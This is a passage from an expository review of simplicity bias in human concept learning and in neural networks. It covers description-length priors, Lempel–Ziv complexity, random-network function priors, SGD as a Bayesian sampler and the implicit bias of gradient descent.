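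The phrase "not both" alone can express every concept in the table's other languages, but some ordinary concepts become long. For example, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". This language fits people's answers clearly worse than the best one does. But removing the preference for short formulas raises the log loss by 2,825, more than five times as much as switching from the best language to "not both". The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for a simplicity preference than for any particular language.

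The results do not single out one language. A statistical test found no difference between the first three languages in the table, and the language built from "and", "or" and "not" best predicted the average difficulty of concepts. The models also had to treat nearly half of the labels shown to people as random noise.

In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs found a similar result for visual concepts. Their model, which used a mental language, came closer to people's answers than two similarity models did, including one that took its features from a deep neural network.

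### Simplicity against probability

In the experiments so far, people usually had no separate information about how probable each hypothesis was. In 2007, Tania Lombrozo gave participants this information and asked them to explain an alien's two symptoms, either by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that each cause one. For example, if the single disease affects one alien in 200 and each of the others independently affects one in ten, having both of the others is twice as common as having the single disease. A reasoner who trusts these figures should then prefer the two-disease explanation.

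Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred an explanation with more causes, such as two diseases instead of one. Those who chose a single disease when it was improbable also tended to overestimate how common it was. The preference for one disease disappeared when the figures clearly supported two. People therefore seem to use simplicity like a prior when probabilities are missing or uncertain, though counting causes is different from counting the symbols in a formula.

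A preference for simplicity can also come from the evidence itself, as when five heads in ten tosses favoured a fair coin over one of unknown bias. In preregistered experiments first reported in 2023, Eugenio Piasini and colleagues tested whether people penalise flexible hypotheses in this way. Participants judged which of two shapes had produced a noisy cloud of dots. A long curve can pass near many different clouds, so averaging its fit over all its points counts against it when a more compact shape fits about as well.

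People tended to choose the simpler shape, in line with the Bayesian penalty. They kept doing so when the task put this preference at a disadvantage, while some artificial neural networks adapted. An ideal reasoner would also adapt, so the result suggests that people follow a habit that usually agrees with Bayesian averaging, rather than doing a new calculation for each task.

### Whether people consider many hypotheses or only a few

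Even a good approximation to the full posterior may be too much for a person to compute. On a rival account, which Goodman and colleagues themselves prefer, people consider only one or a few hypotheses, drawn at random with probabilities close to the posterior. This account differs on how people use the prior weights, but it still needs those weights and does not explain where they come from.

Averages over many people cannot show whether each person follows one rule or weighs several. Suppose rule A has 70% of the posterior weight and rule B has 30%, and that they disagree about ten objects. If each person draws one rule and follows it, 70% of the answers about each object will agree with A. The same is true if each person keeps both rules in mind and answers each question separately, with a 70% chance of agreeing with A. But 70% of people will agree with A on all ten objects in the first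 case, and only about 3% in the second.

Robert Nosofsky and colleagues trained people on the nine objects described earlier, then recorded each person's answers about seven new ones. A model that exactly predicts the average answer to every question, but treats a person's answers as independent of each other, has an R² of only 0.24 for individual people's patterns of answers. Goodman and colleagues' model, which draws one rule for each person, reaches 0.85. Piantadosi and colleagues likewise saw many participants make mistakes for a while, then answer almost perfectly from some point on. Average accuracy rose gradually because people reached this point at different times.

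These results count against the idea that people use the full posterior to answer each question separately, but they are compatible with people weighing many rules and then settling on one. In Piantadosi and colleagues' model, at most ten hypotheses have nearly all the weight at any time, so considering a handful would give almost the same predictions as considering them all.

People can still make good decisions using few samples. Suppose someone knows that one of two options is right with probability 0.9. They would be right 90% of the time if they always picked that option, 82% if they followed a single random draw from the posterior, and 88% if they followed the majority of three draws. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that if drawing samples takes time, people may do best overall by making many quick decisions from very few samples each. Vul and Harold Pashler had already found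 that when people guess the answer to a factual question twice, the average of their guesses is more accurate than either guess. That would not happen if each guess were the same summary of everything the person knew.

The order of examples gives another test. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent examples, so their order does not affect the full posterior. A person who holds only one hypothesis at a time may keep it until an example contradicts it, so early examples can have a lasting influence. Goodman and colleagues note that psychologists have sometimes found early examples to count for more. But forgetting also makes order matter. In Piantadosi and colleagues' fitted models, which use the posterior over many formulas, an example from ten steps back has about a tenth of the influence of a recent one. An order effect is therefore evidence against a full posterior with perfect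 memory, but does not by itself show that people consider few hypotheses.

Prompting people with examples separates the accounts better. Suppose someone sees a table in a photograph and estimates the probability that it also contains an object whose name begins with C. Mentioning a chair or a cannon as an example does not change the question, so an estimate based on the full posterior should stay the same. If people think of only a few objects, mentioning a chair should raise their estimate by reminding them of something likely, and mentioning a cannon should lower it by starting their search among unlikely objects. In 2017 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found, in a single kind of experiment, that typical examples raised estimates and untypical ones lowered them, which is hard to reconcile with people having already weighed every possibility.

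### Fitting a rule and representing it

A model can fit people's answers even if their minds contain nothing like its prior. RULEX, for example, tries simple rules first and adds exceptions when they fail. It assigns no weights to formulas, yet it predicts the individual patterns in Nosofsky's experiment as well as Goodman and colleagues' model does, with an R² of 0.86. Any procedure that tries short rules first and stops when one works well enough will seem to favour short rules. Goodman and colleagues accept this. They present their model as an analysis of the problem people solve, and leave open how people solve it.

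Description lengths are also very flexible. Any prior can be turned into a code, so a researcher who chose the language after seeing the answers could describe any set of preferences as a preference for brevity. The test on new sequences limits this freedom, because the language and its probabilities have to predict answers that weren't used to choose them, but several languages passed it about equally well.

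Limited memory could produce some of the same results. If people thought of long and short rules equally often but forgot the long ones more easily, they would also do worse on complex concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues kept the earlier examples on the screen, which reduced the need to remember them, but participants still had to remember the rule they were considering.

People could follow a grammar's weights exactly without storing them. Someone who makes up rules by combining familiar concepts at random, as a grammar does, will produce short rules more often than long ones, and the prior weight of a rule is how often it comes to mind.

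## The bias of networks with random parameters

A neural network with random parameters also gives some functions more weight than others, without storing a weight for each function. Each draw of the parameters determines one function, and the function-space prior P(f) is the probability, before any training, that this function is f.

### Counting functions

To estimate P(f), a computer draws a set of parameters at random, runs the network on every possible input and records the outputs. It repeats this many times and counts how often each set of outputs occurs. If each input is seven bits long, the outputs form a string of 128 bits, listed in the numerical order of the inputs from 0000000 to 1111111.

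Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this test on a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 40 units each. The units used ReLU, a common activation function (a rule that turns a unit's sum into its output) that passes on the sum only if it is positive.

Some functions appeared many times in the largest sample, which had 10^10 draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than 1 in 10^18. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function of rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore accounts for about 1% of all draws and the tenth most common for about 0.1%. This pattern is Zipf's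 law, which also describes word frequencies in text. Other distributions of the parameters gave nearly the same curve.

If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment could observe only about ten of these orders of magnitude, and applying the law to the rest is extrapolation, because a function with a probability of 10^-20 will almost certainly not appear in 10^10 draws.

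The result here is not explained by the network being able to compute only simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives a width at which a ReLU network can compute every labelling of its inputs, which is 40 for seven inputs and two hidden layers. A network that could compute only simple functions would also seem to favour them, and *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) found this artificial bias in some networks designed for quantum computers.

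### Lempel–Ziv complexity

Testing whether the frequent functions are simple requires a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, which rules out Kolmogorov complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a measure based on a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains that later versions of the method became the basis of Zip files.

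The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word continues as long as it could be a copy of something that started earlier in the string, and ends with the first bit that makes this impossible. Take the string 00101001, which gives the outputs of a function of three yes/no inputs. The first word is 0. The second bit could be a copy of the first, but 01 has not occurred before, so the second word is 01. From the fourth bit on, 0, 01 and 010 could be copies of what starts at the second bit, but 0100 could not, so the third word is 0100. The remaining bit, 1, is the fourth word.

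For a string x of n bits, the complexity is

K(x) = log₂ n × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

where N is the number of words. Strings of only zeros or only ones get log₂ n instead. The example has four words in either direction, so its complexity is 3 × 4 = 12 bits.

| Outputs | When the function says "yes" | Words | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | never | (special case) | 3 bits |
| 00001111 | the first feature is 1 | 0, 0001, 111 | 9 bits |
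| 01010101 | the third feature is 1 | 0, 1, 010101 | 9 bits |
| 00101001 | the input is 010, 100 or 111 | 0, 01, 0100, 1 | 12 bits |

Writing down an eight-bit string takes at most eight bits, not 12, so the figures are useful only for comparing strings. They also depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible for simple orders such as the numerical one.

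In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the functions with high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues did not plot functions that came up only once. Such a function has an estimated probability of 10^-8, but its true probability could be 10^-15.

### Why the bound works in only one direction

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this result because of an upper bound that Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues published in 2018 for many kinds of process that turn random inputs into outputs:

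P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the measured complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network and on the measure but not on f.

A short argument for the bound turns the prior into a code in which each function f has a codeword of −log₂ P(f) bits, rounded up. A program that contains this codeword and a description of the network can print f. In principle, it can try every parameter setting, since a computer can store only finitely many, then compute the probabilities, reconstruct the code and decode the codeword. The program's length is about −log₂ P(f) plus a constant c for the description of the network and the procedure, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most −log₂ P(f) + c. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1 and b = c. When a compression score replaces Kolmogorov complexity, a and b can take other values.

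This argument gives no useful bound for a network with seven inputs. A program that describes the network and the procedure takes more than 128 bits, while a function of seven inputs never needs much more than 128 bits, so the right-hand side is about 1 or more for every function. The argument becomes informative as the number of inputs n grows, because a typical function needs about 2^n bits and the description of the network grows much more slowly. For small networks, the evidence for the bound comes from the sampling.

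The bound also does not imply any bias, since a prior that gives all 2^128 functions the same weight satisfies it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that if a network is biased, its bias will follow the bound.

The bound implies that frequent functions are simple, but it allows simple functions to be rare. For example, the parity function, which outputs "yes" when an odd number of features are 1, has a very short program. A network without hidden layers cannot compute it, so its probability there is 0, which satisfies any upper bound. The compression score also does not reflect how simple parity is. For seven features, it gives parity 91 bits, compared with 21 for a single feature.

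Dingle and colleagues also showed that a random draw usually produces a function whose probability is close to the bound on a logarithmic scale. Simple functions with very low probability are therefore rarely seen in samples, but they matter if one of them is the function to be learned. The Solomonoff–Levin prior gives no simple function such a low probability, because of its dominance property.

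### Weakening the bias

The bias of ReLU networks barely changes with the distribution of their parameters, so experiments with them could not show whether the bias or some other property makes networks predict well. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem by using tanh, an activation function that maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1.

They used ten layers of 40 units and drew the parameters from a bell curve around zero, whose width σ they varied from 1 to 8. At small widths, a tanh network is in the ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike with each layer. At large widths it is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow until similar inputs have unrelated outputs. ReLU networks do not switch in this way. Doubling all the factors and constants in a ReLU layer doubles its outputs without changing their signs, whereas doubling them in a tanh layer pushes its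 outputs towards -1 or 1.

Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 sets of parameters to estimate the priors. At σ = 1, the tanh network's prior resembled that of a ReLU network. The bias towards simple functions weakened as σ rose, but they estimated that even at σ = 8 the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Despite this ratio, a function drawn at random at σ = 8 is almost always complex.

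This is because the number of functions at each level of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and the functions of complexity 100 together have as much weight as those of complexity 50. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ = 1. If the probabilities fall only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 together have 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much weight as those of complexity 50. Even with the factor of 10^25 at σ = 8, the simplest functions would each come up only about once in 30 trillion draws, because the average function has a probability of 3 × 10^-39.

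Zipf's law describes the same balance. About 2^K functions are at least as simple as one of complexity K, so that function's rank in order of simplicity is about 2^K, and its probability of 2^−K is about one divided by its rank. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, argues that efficient learning requires a prior of this form. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error on new cases is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, many functions become too hard to learn.

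The weaker bias was associated with worse predictions. Mingard and colleagues used a variant of SGD to train the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every example, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ = 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. For three targets, they repeated the training from 1,000 different starting points. At σ = 1, the function the network reached most often was usually simpler than the target, while at σ = 8 the functions were usually more complex.

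Another experiment used 100 training examples and rejected any result above a chosen limit on complexity. As the limit rose beyond the complexity of the target, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fitted the examples made steadily more errors. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with σ = 1, because that network rarely reached the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, the network with σ = 1 found no solutions of complexity above about 70, and the one with σ = 8 found none below about 70.

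### Predicting the functions that training finds

Changing σ also changes where training starts, so part of the difference could be due to how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the trained networks' functions from the prior, without using SGD in the prediction. Let ε(f) be the fraction of all 128 inputs that f gets wrong. Averaged over training sets S with m examples, Bayes' rule gives approximately

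P(f | S) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m

where the last factor is the probability that f fits all m examples by luck. There are far too many functions to calculate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its total prior probability by the average of the last factor over the five functions with the fewest errors.

The predicted distributions over complexity matched the main features of those from SGD for three targets, several training set sizes, and both the strongly and the weakly biased network. Using one function or 50 instead of five changed little. The match for the weakly biased network (σ = 8) suggests that it predicts badly because of its prior and not mainly because training goes wrong.

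The prediction is still rough. For example, the formula treats the examples as independent draws, so it gives a function with 16 errors a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of fitting 64 examples. If the examples are 64 different inputs out of 128, the true chance is about 1 in 190,000. It is also easier to predict how complex the resulting function will be than to predict which function it will be. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that results about random networks do not determine how much of the bias survives training, which is a separate question for larger networks.

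### Images

For images, sampling cannot estimate the probability of a single function, because no labelling of 1,000 photographs is likely to come up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They drew 250 random labellings of 1,000 photographs from a network designed for images. The more probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs whose label would change if the input changed slightly.

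They also used the prior to bound the error of a learner that picks among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior weight. The bound is like the one for description lengths, but uses the probability that random parameters fit the whole training set in place of a single hypothesis's weight. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits, divided into 0–4 and 5–9, the image network's error was 2.3% and the bound was 13.4%. That bound implies that random parameters would label all 10,000 images correctly with a probability of roughly 10^-620, compared with about 10^-3010 if all labellings had equal weight. On photographs of animals and vehicles, the error was 32% and the bound was 48.5%, hardly better than guessing. The bound applies to SGD only if SGD picks functions roughly as this learner does.

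Mingard and colleagues repeated their comparison of different widths σ on the same two kinds of image. With larger σ, random tanh networks were more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio, and trained ones were worse at classifying new images. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They could not calculate a predicted posterior for networks this large, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence for seven inputs.

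### Short formulas in discrete networks

There is a more exact account of which functions count as simple for discrete networks, whose parameters can take only certain separate values. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied these networks in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. Mingard presents this work in his thesis, with a proof that the networks correspond one-to-one to formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such formulas have the same shape as those in Goodman and colleagues' grammar, a series of alternatives that each list some conditions. The prior exponentially favours functions whose shortest such formula is short.

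A toy network shows how random parameters can have this effect. Suppose there are two features and two hidden units. Each unit requires a feature to be 1, requires it to be 0, or ignores it, with a probability of 1/3 each. The output unit ignores each hidden unit with probability 1/2, and says "yes" if any unit it does not ignore has its requirements met. Counting all the cases gives these probabilities:

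| Function | Conditions in its shortest formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 25/324 |
| x1 and x2 | 2, in one alternative | 19/324 |
| x1 or x2 | 2, in two alternatives | 6/324 |
| x1 or x2, but not both | 4, in two alternatives | 2/324 |

The network can compute "x1" with one hidden unit. The output unit can then ignore the second hidden unit, or the second can repeat "x1" or add something redundant, such as "x1 and x2". Computing "x1 or x2, but not both" requires both hidden units with particular settings, so only their order can vary.

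The formulas also help explain why some simple functions are rare. The parity of seven features can be stated in one short English sentence, but its shortest formula has 64 alternatives with seven conditions each. This makes parity among the most complex functions by this measure. According to Mingard, discrete networks can learn functions with short formulas but not those with long ones. The exact correspondence does not extend to ordinary networks, whose parameters vary continuously.

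### Other activation functions

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, tested how much the bias depends on a network's components. Most of their networks had two inputs, each a number between −1 and 1, and one output. They drew the parameters at random, evaluated each network on a grid of points and displayed the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture, and a complex function gives one that looks like noise.

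Their main measure is the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, weighted by the strength of each wave. For instance, a wave of frequency 1 with strength 8 and a wave of frequency 5 with strength 2 give (8 × 1 + 2 × 5)/10 = 1.8. Low values mean the function varies slowly.

Almost all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, at every depth from one to six layers and with parameters up to ten times their usual size. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, behaved almost the same way, but their functions had slightly higher frequencies when the networks were deeper or the parameters larger. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the frequency rose sharply with depth and parameter size. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias depends on particular components and is not a general property of neural networks.

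This is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' finding that even chaotic tanh networks are strongly biased toward simple functions. They compared the probability of one simple function with that of one complex function, while Teney and colleagues measured what a typical draw looks like. A simple function can be vastly more probable than any particular complex one even when nearly every draw is complex. In the limit of infinitely many layers, however, chaotic tanh networks give every function the same probability, as Mingard's thesis shows.

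Other components also affect the frequency. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low for all the activation functions, even in deep networks. With layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread, the size of the parameters had almost no effect on the frequency. Gating, which multiplies some units' outputs by others', raised the frequency even with ReLU. Adding more units to a layer had no effect.

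Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by using the strengths of the waves as its parameters. With random parameters, its functions looked like white noise. SGD could train this network, but it was useless in practice, so having many parameters and fitting the data is not enough for good predictions. Designers can also choose or learn activation functions that favour complex functions, which is useful for some tasks.

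The same components affected GPT-2, a language model from 2019, when it was untrained and had random parameters. Teney and colleagues gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had it generate 100 more. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. This test measures the complexity of the generated sequences rather than of the model's function from inputs to outputs, so it is only loosely comparable to the experiments with seven inputs.

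### Whether the result depends on the measure

Other measures of simplicity could rank functions differently from Lempel–Ziv complexity, just as a different universal machine can. A bias that appeared only under this measure might reflect how the compression method works. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities from the same sample with several other measures, including the number of operations in a short formula for the function and how often the output changes when one or two inputs change. Probability fell as complexity rose on every measure. Teney and colleagues likewise found that wave frequency, compressibility and a measure based on polynomials agreed closely across their networks.

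The measures partly overlap, so they are not independent evidence. A function that is almost always "no" compresses well, has a short formula and rarely changes its output. The bias could therefore be a preference for lopsided functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* studies this preference. Entropy here depends only on the proportion of "yes" outputs, and is highest when half of them are "yes". The paper proves that this preference grows with the number of layers in infinitely wide ReLU networks.

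Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether lopsidedness explains all of the bias by training networks on targets that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs. These targets all have the same entropy, but their Lempel–Ziv complexity varies widely, since 0101… is much simpler than a typical random string with equally many 0s and 1s. The networks still made fewer errors on the targets with lower complexity, so their bias is not just towards lopsided functions.

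Lempel–Ziv complexity does not capture the bias fully either. The networks also predicted fairly well on some targets generated by other random networks, even though these targets had the highest possible Lempel–Ziv complexity. On truly random targets, they did no better than guessing. The network-generated targets must therefore have had some regularity that the networks' bias favours and the compression method misses.

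## What training adds to the bias

Random parameters are already more likely to compute simple functions, but SGD need not find functions in proportion to their probability under random parameters. Suppose functions f and g both fit the training data, and random parameters compute f three times as often as g. If SGD also finds f three times as often, training has only ruled out the functions that don't fit. If SGD finds f thirty times as often, training has added a further bias toward f.

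To measure what training adds to the bias, researchers compare two groups of networks that fit the same training set perfectly. They train one group with SGD from many random starting points and find the other by guess and check, drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit. For a fair comparison, the random draws and the starting points have to come from the same distribution.

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. A network whose outputs were coin tosses would need about 4 billion random draws, on average, to fit 32 yes/no labels, and each further label would double that number. Larger comparisons therefore need an indirect estimate of what the random draws would do.

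### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two groups on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, labelled odd or even. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They trained it a million times, stopped each run once it fitted every training image, and recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. In place of guess and check, they conditioned a Gaussian process, the mathematical model of a very wide network, on the training labels and took a million samples from it.

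The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the samples. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several variants of SGD, and for film reviews, measurements of the ionosphere and images of clothing. They concluded that the prior mainly determines what SGD finds, and that the training method and its settings matter less.

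The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate the probability of any pattern of errors by multiplying 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore also agree on the probabilities of the patterns. The Gaussian process also only approximates random draws of a finite network, and in the main experiment it had to produce outputs close to +1 or −1, which is stricter than getting the labels right.

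### The volume hypothesis

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. It holds that, among the parameter settings with zero training error, those that predict new cases well take up much more of parameter space than those that predict badly. If so, SGD finds good settings because most settings that fit the training data are good. Chiang and colleagues used guess and check on finite networks and reported that the networks it found predicted about as well as those trained by SGD.

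Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test with two classes and at most 32 training examples, and found that randomly drawn networks predicted worse than those trained with SGD. They attributed the earlier result to the way Chiang and colleagues had set the starting parameters and scaled the loss. They ran SGD without weight decay or other common aids to generalisation, so these cannot explain its advantage. Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026, using simulation methods from molecular physics and larger training sets. In many of their tasks, most parameter settings with low training loss predicted as well as those found by SGD or better.

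Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks in which each parameter is either 1 or −1, so their smallest network, with 75,958 parameters, has 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, to estimate how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

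The algorithm walks through parameter space by flipping a few parameters at a time, and keeps a running estimate of the count for every combination. It is less likely to accept a move into a combination with a higher estimated count, and it raises a combination's estimate with each visit. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. If settings with 70% test accuracy are a million times as common as settings with 80%, an ordinary random walk would almost never find the better ones. This algorithm corrects the imbalance by accepting only one in a million attempted moves from 80% to 70%. The longest run took 645 hours.

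The number of settings that fit all the training examples peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a setting drawn at random from them would almost certainly score close to it. The table compares this peak with the test accuracy that gradient descent reaches for the smallest network. There were ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Digits: random draws | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random draws | Clothing: gradient descent |
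|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent used all the training images at every step. SGD with small batches had a lower average accuracy than full-batch gradient descent in 16 of the 18 comparisons across three networks, so gradient descent's advantage over random draws does not come from the randomness of the batches.

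Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Gradient descent's lead shrank in every case when the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in five of six cases for full gradient descent but in only three of six for SGD.

A lead in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 digits, random draws made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 digits they made 2.2 times as many. For clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The digit results therefore give little reason to think random draws will catch up, though the clothing results give some. Neither result shows whether they would catch up in ordinary networks, whose parameters vary continuously.

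In theory, random draws should predict well given enough examples. Suppose a small network with w units in each of d layers closely approximates the target, and someone draws a larger network, with W units in each of D layers, uniformly from the settings that fit n examples. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the larger network's chance of a wrong answer on a new case is at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 100,000, although the large network has more than 9 million parameters. The bound adapts to the smallest network that explains the data, even if nobody knows its size. A version of the theorem also allows for some wrong training labels. These results only give upper limits on the error of random draws, so they don't show whether SGD does better.

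### The solution nearest to the start

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews research on implicit bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to favour some well-fitting solutions over others when the loss has no added penalty. Linear regression is the easiest case to work out.

Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and the only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the answer 5. Every pair (a, b) with a + 2b = 5 fits this example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The squared error is (a + 2b − 5)², and a small change in b affects it twice as much as the same change in a. Gradient descent therefore changes b by twice as much as a. If it starts at (0, 0), it can only move along the line b = 2a, which meets the line of solutions at (1, 2).

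The norm of a solution is its distance from (0, 0). Of all the solutions, (1, 2) has the smallest norm because the two lines meet at a right angle. The argument extends to any number of parameters and examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Moving from one solution to another leaves the predictions on those inputs unchanged, so the move is always perpendicular to the steps. From any other start, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to that start. For example, from (3, 0) it reaches (3.4, 0.8).

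Suppose a and b start at independent random values from the same bell curve around 0. Gradient descent moves this starting point only at right angles to the line of solutions, so its position along the line doesn't change. For a bell curve, that position is independent of the point's distance from the line. The end points therefore have exactly the same distribution as the starting points would if we kept only those that fit. In this model, gradient descent is a perfect Bayesian sampler, even though it only moves downhill. If a and b start at zero instead, it always returns the solution in the middle of that distribution.

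The solution with the smallest norm does not always have the shortest description. The solution (5, 0) has only one non-zero parameter, yet its norm is more than twice that of (1, 2).

Similar results hold for classification. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent with a standard loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Deep networks are harder to analyse, and Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that no explicit penalty captures all the effects of gradient-based training on them.

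### Fitting simple functions first

A network also learns some features faster than others during training. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, where the features are uncorrelated and average zero, but x₁ is typically ten times as large as x₂. The network computes ax₁ + bx₂, with a and b starting at zero. Errors in a then affect the loss 100 times as much as equal errors in b, so if each step of gradient descent halves the error in a, it removes only 0.5% of the error in b. After ten steps, a has reached 99.9% of its final value and b about 5%, so a network that stopped there would in effect be using only x₁.

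Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Two papers from 2019 made this more precise. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks fit slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a linear classifier could explain almost all of a network's improvement in the first passes through the data.

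Later work described the stages by the statistics a network relies on. In 2024 Belrose and colleagues made artificial images that shared only simple statistics with real ones, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels. Networks classified these images well early in training but lost the ability later, presumably because they had begun relying on more complicated patterns. Belrose and colleagues also found signs that language models learn statistics in a similar order.

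The order of learning affects the final function if a simple function fits all the data, because little error then remains to push the network towards a more complicated one. If some labels are wrong, no simple function fits all the data, and the network then memorises the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels for photographs and took only moderately more computing time.

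The order in which a model learns functions does not prove that training adds a preference beyond the prior. In the example with two features, x₁ is ten times as large as x₂, so the model learns the effect of x₁ first, and a model with random a and b usually depends mostly on x₁. The function-space prior of ReLU networks likewise favours slowly varying functions, so the architecture may also be the reason these networks learn such functions first.

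### Small parameters and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In its original form, this amounts to penalising the sum of the squared parameters. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one type of network such a penalty favours functions with short programs.

The network is a looped transformer. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, and at each position it can combine information from other positions. A looped one applies the same layers repeatedly, and Musat's version adds a position to the sequence in every round, so it never runs out of memory and can carry out any program. Each parameter must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and must not exceed a fixed size. For every computable function f that always gives an output, the theorem states that

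min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

θ is the list of parameters, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the pth powers of their absolute values, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The minimum is over all networks of this type that compute f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Let N be the left-hand side for the smallest network. Every non-zero parameter is at least δ in size, so there are at most N of them. A program for f can list each one's position, using about log₂ N bits, and its value, and then simulate the network. So K(f) is at most N log₂ N plus a constant multiple of N.

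In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the non-zero parameters. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, in which 1,000 equal δ and the rest are 0, has about 2^11,400 possible arrangements, so the position of each non-zero parameter stores more than 11 bits. A comparatively small number of other parameters read the table and run the program.

The two sides approach each other slowly. In Musat's construction, a program of n bits needs about n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero parameters in the table. For a program of a billion bits, this is 2.9 times the n/log₂ n in the theorem. A cleverer construction might need fewer, but the theorem gives no precise figure for networks of ordinary size.

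Musat also shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data almost as well as the best possible program, provided the penalty's strength is set correctly for the task's complexity. No algorithm can always find this network, because we could then use its penalised loss to estimate how complex the data are, which no program can do in general. The result also doesn't carry over to networks with randomly drawn parameters. If the parameters are drawn independently, then as the networks grow, either almost none of the draws has a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output.

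### Regions with many equivalent settings

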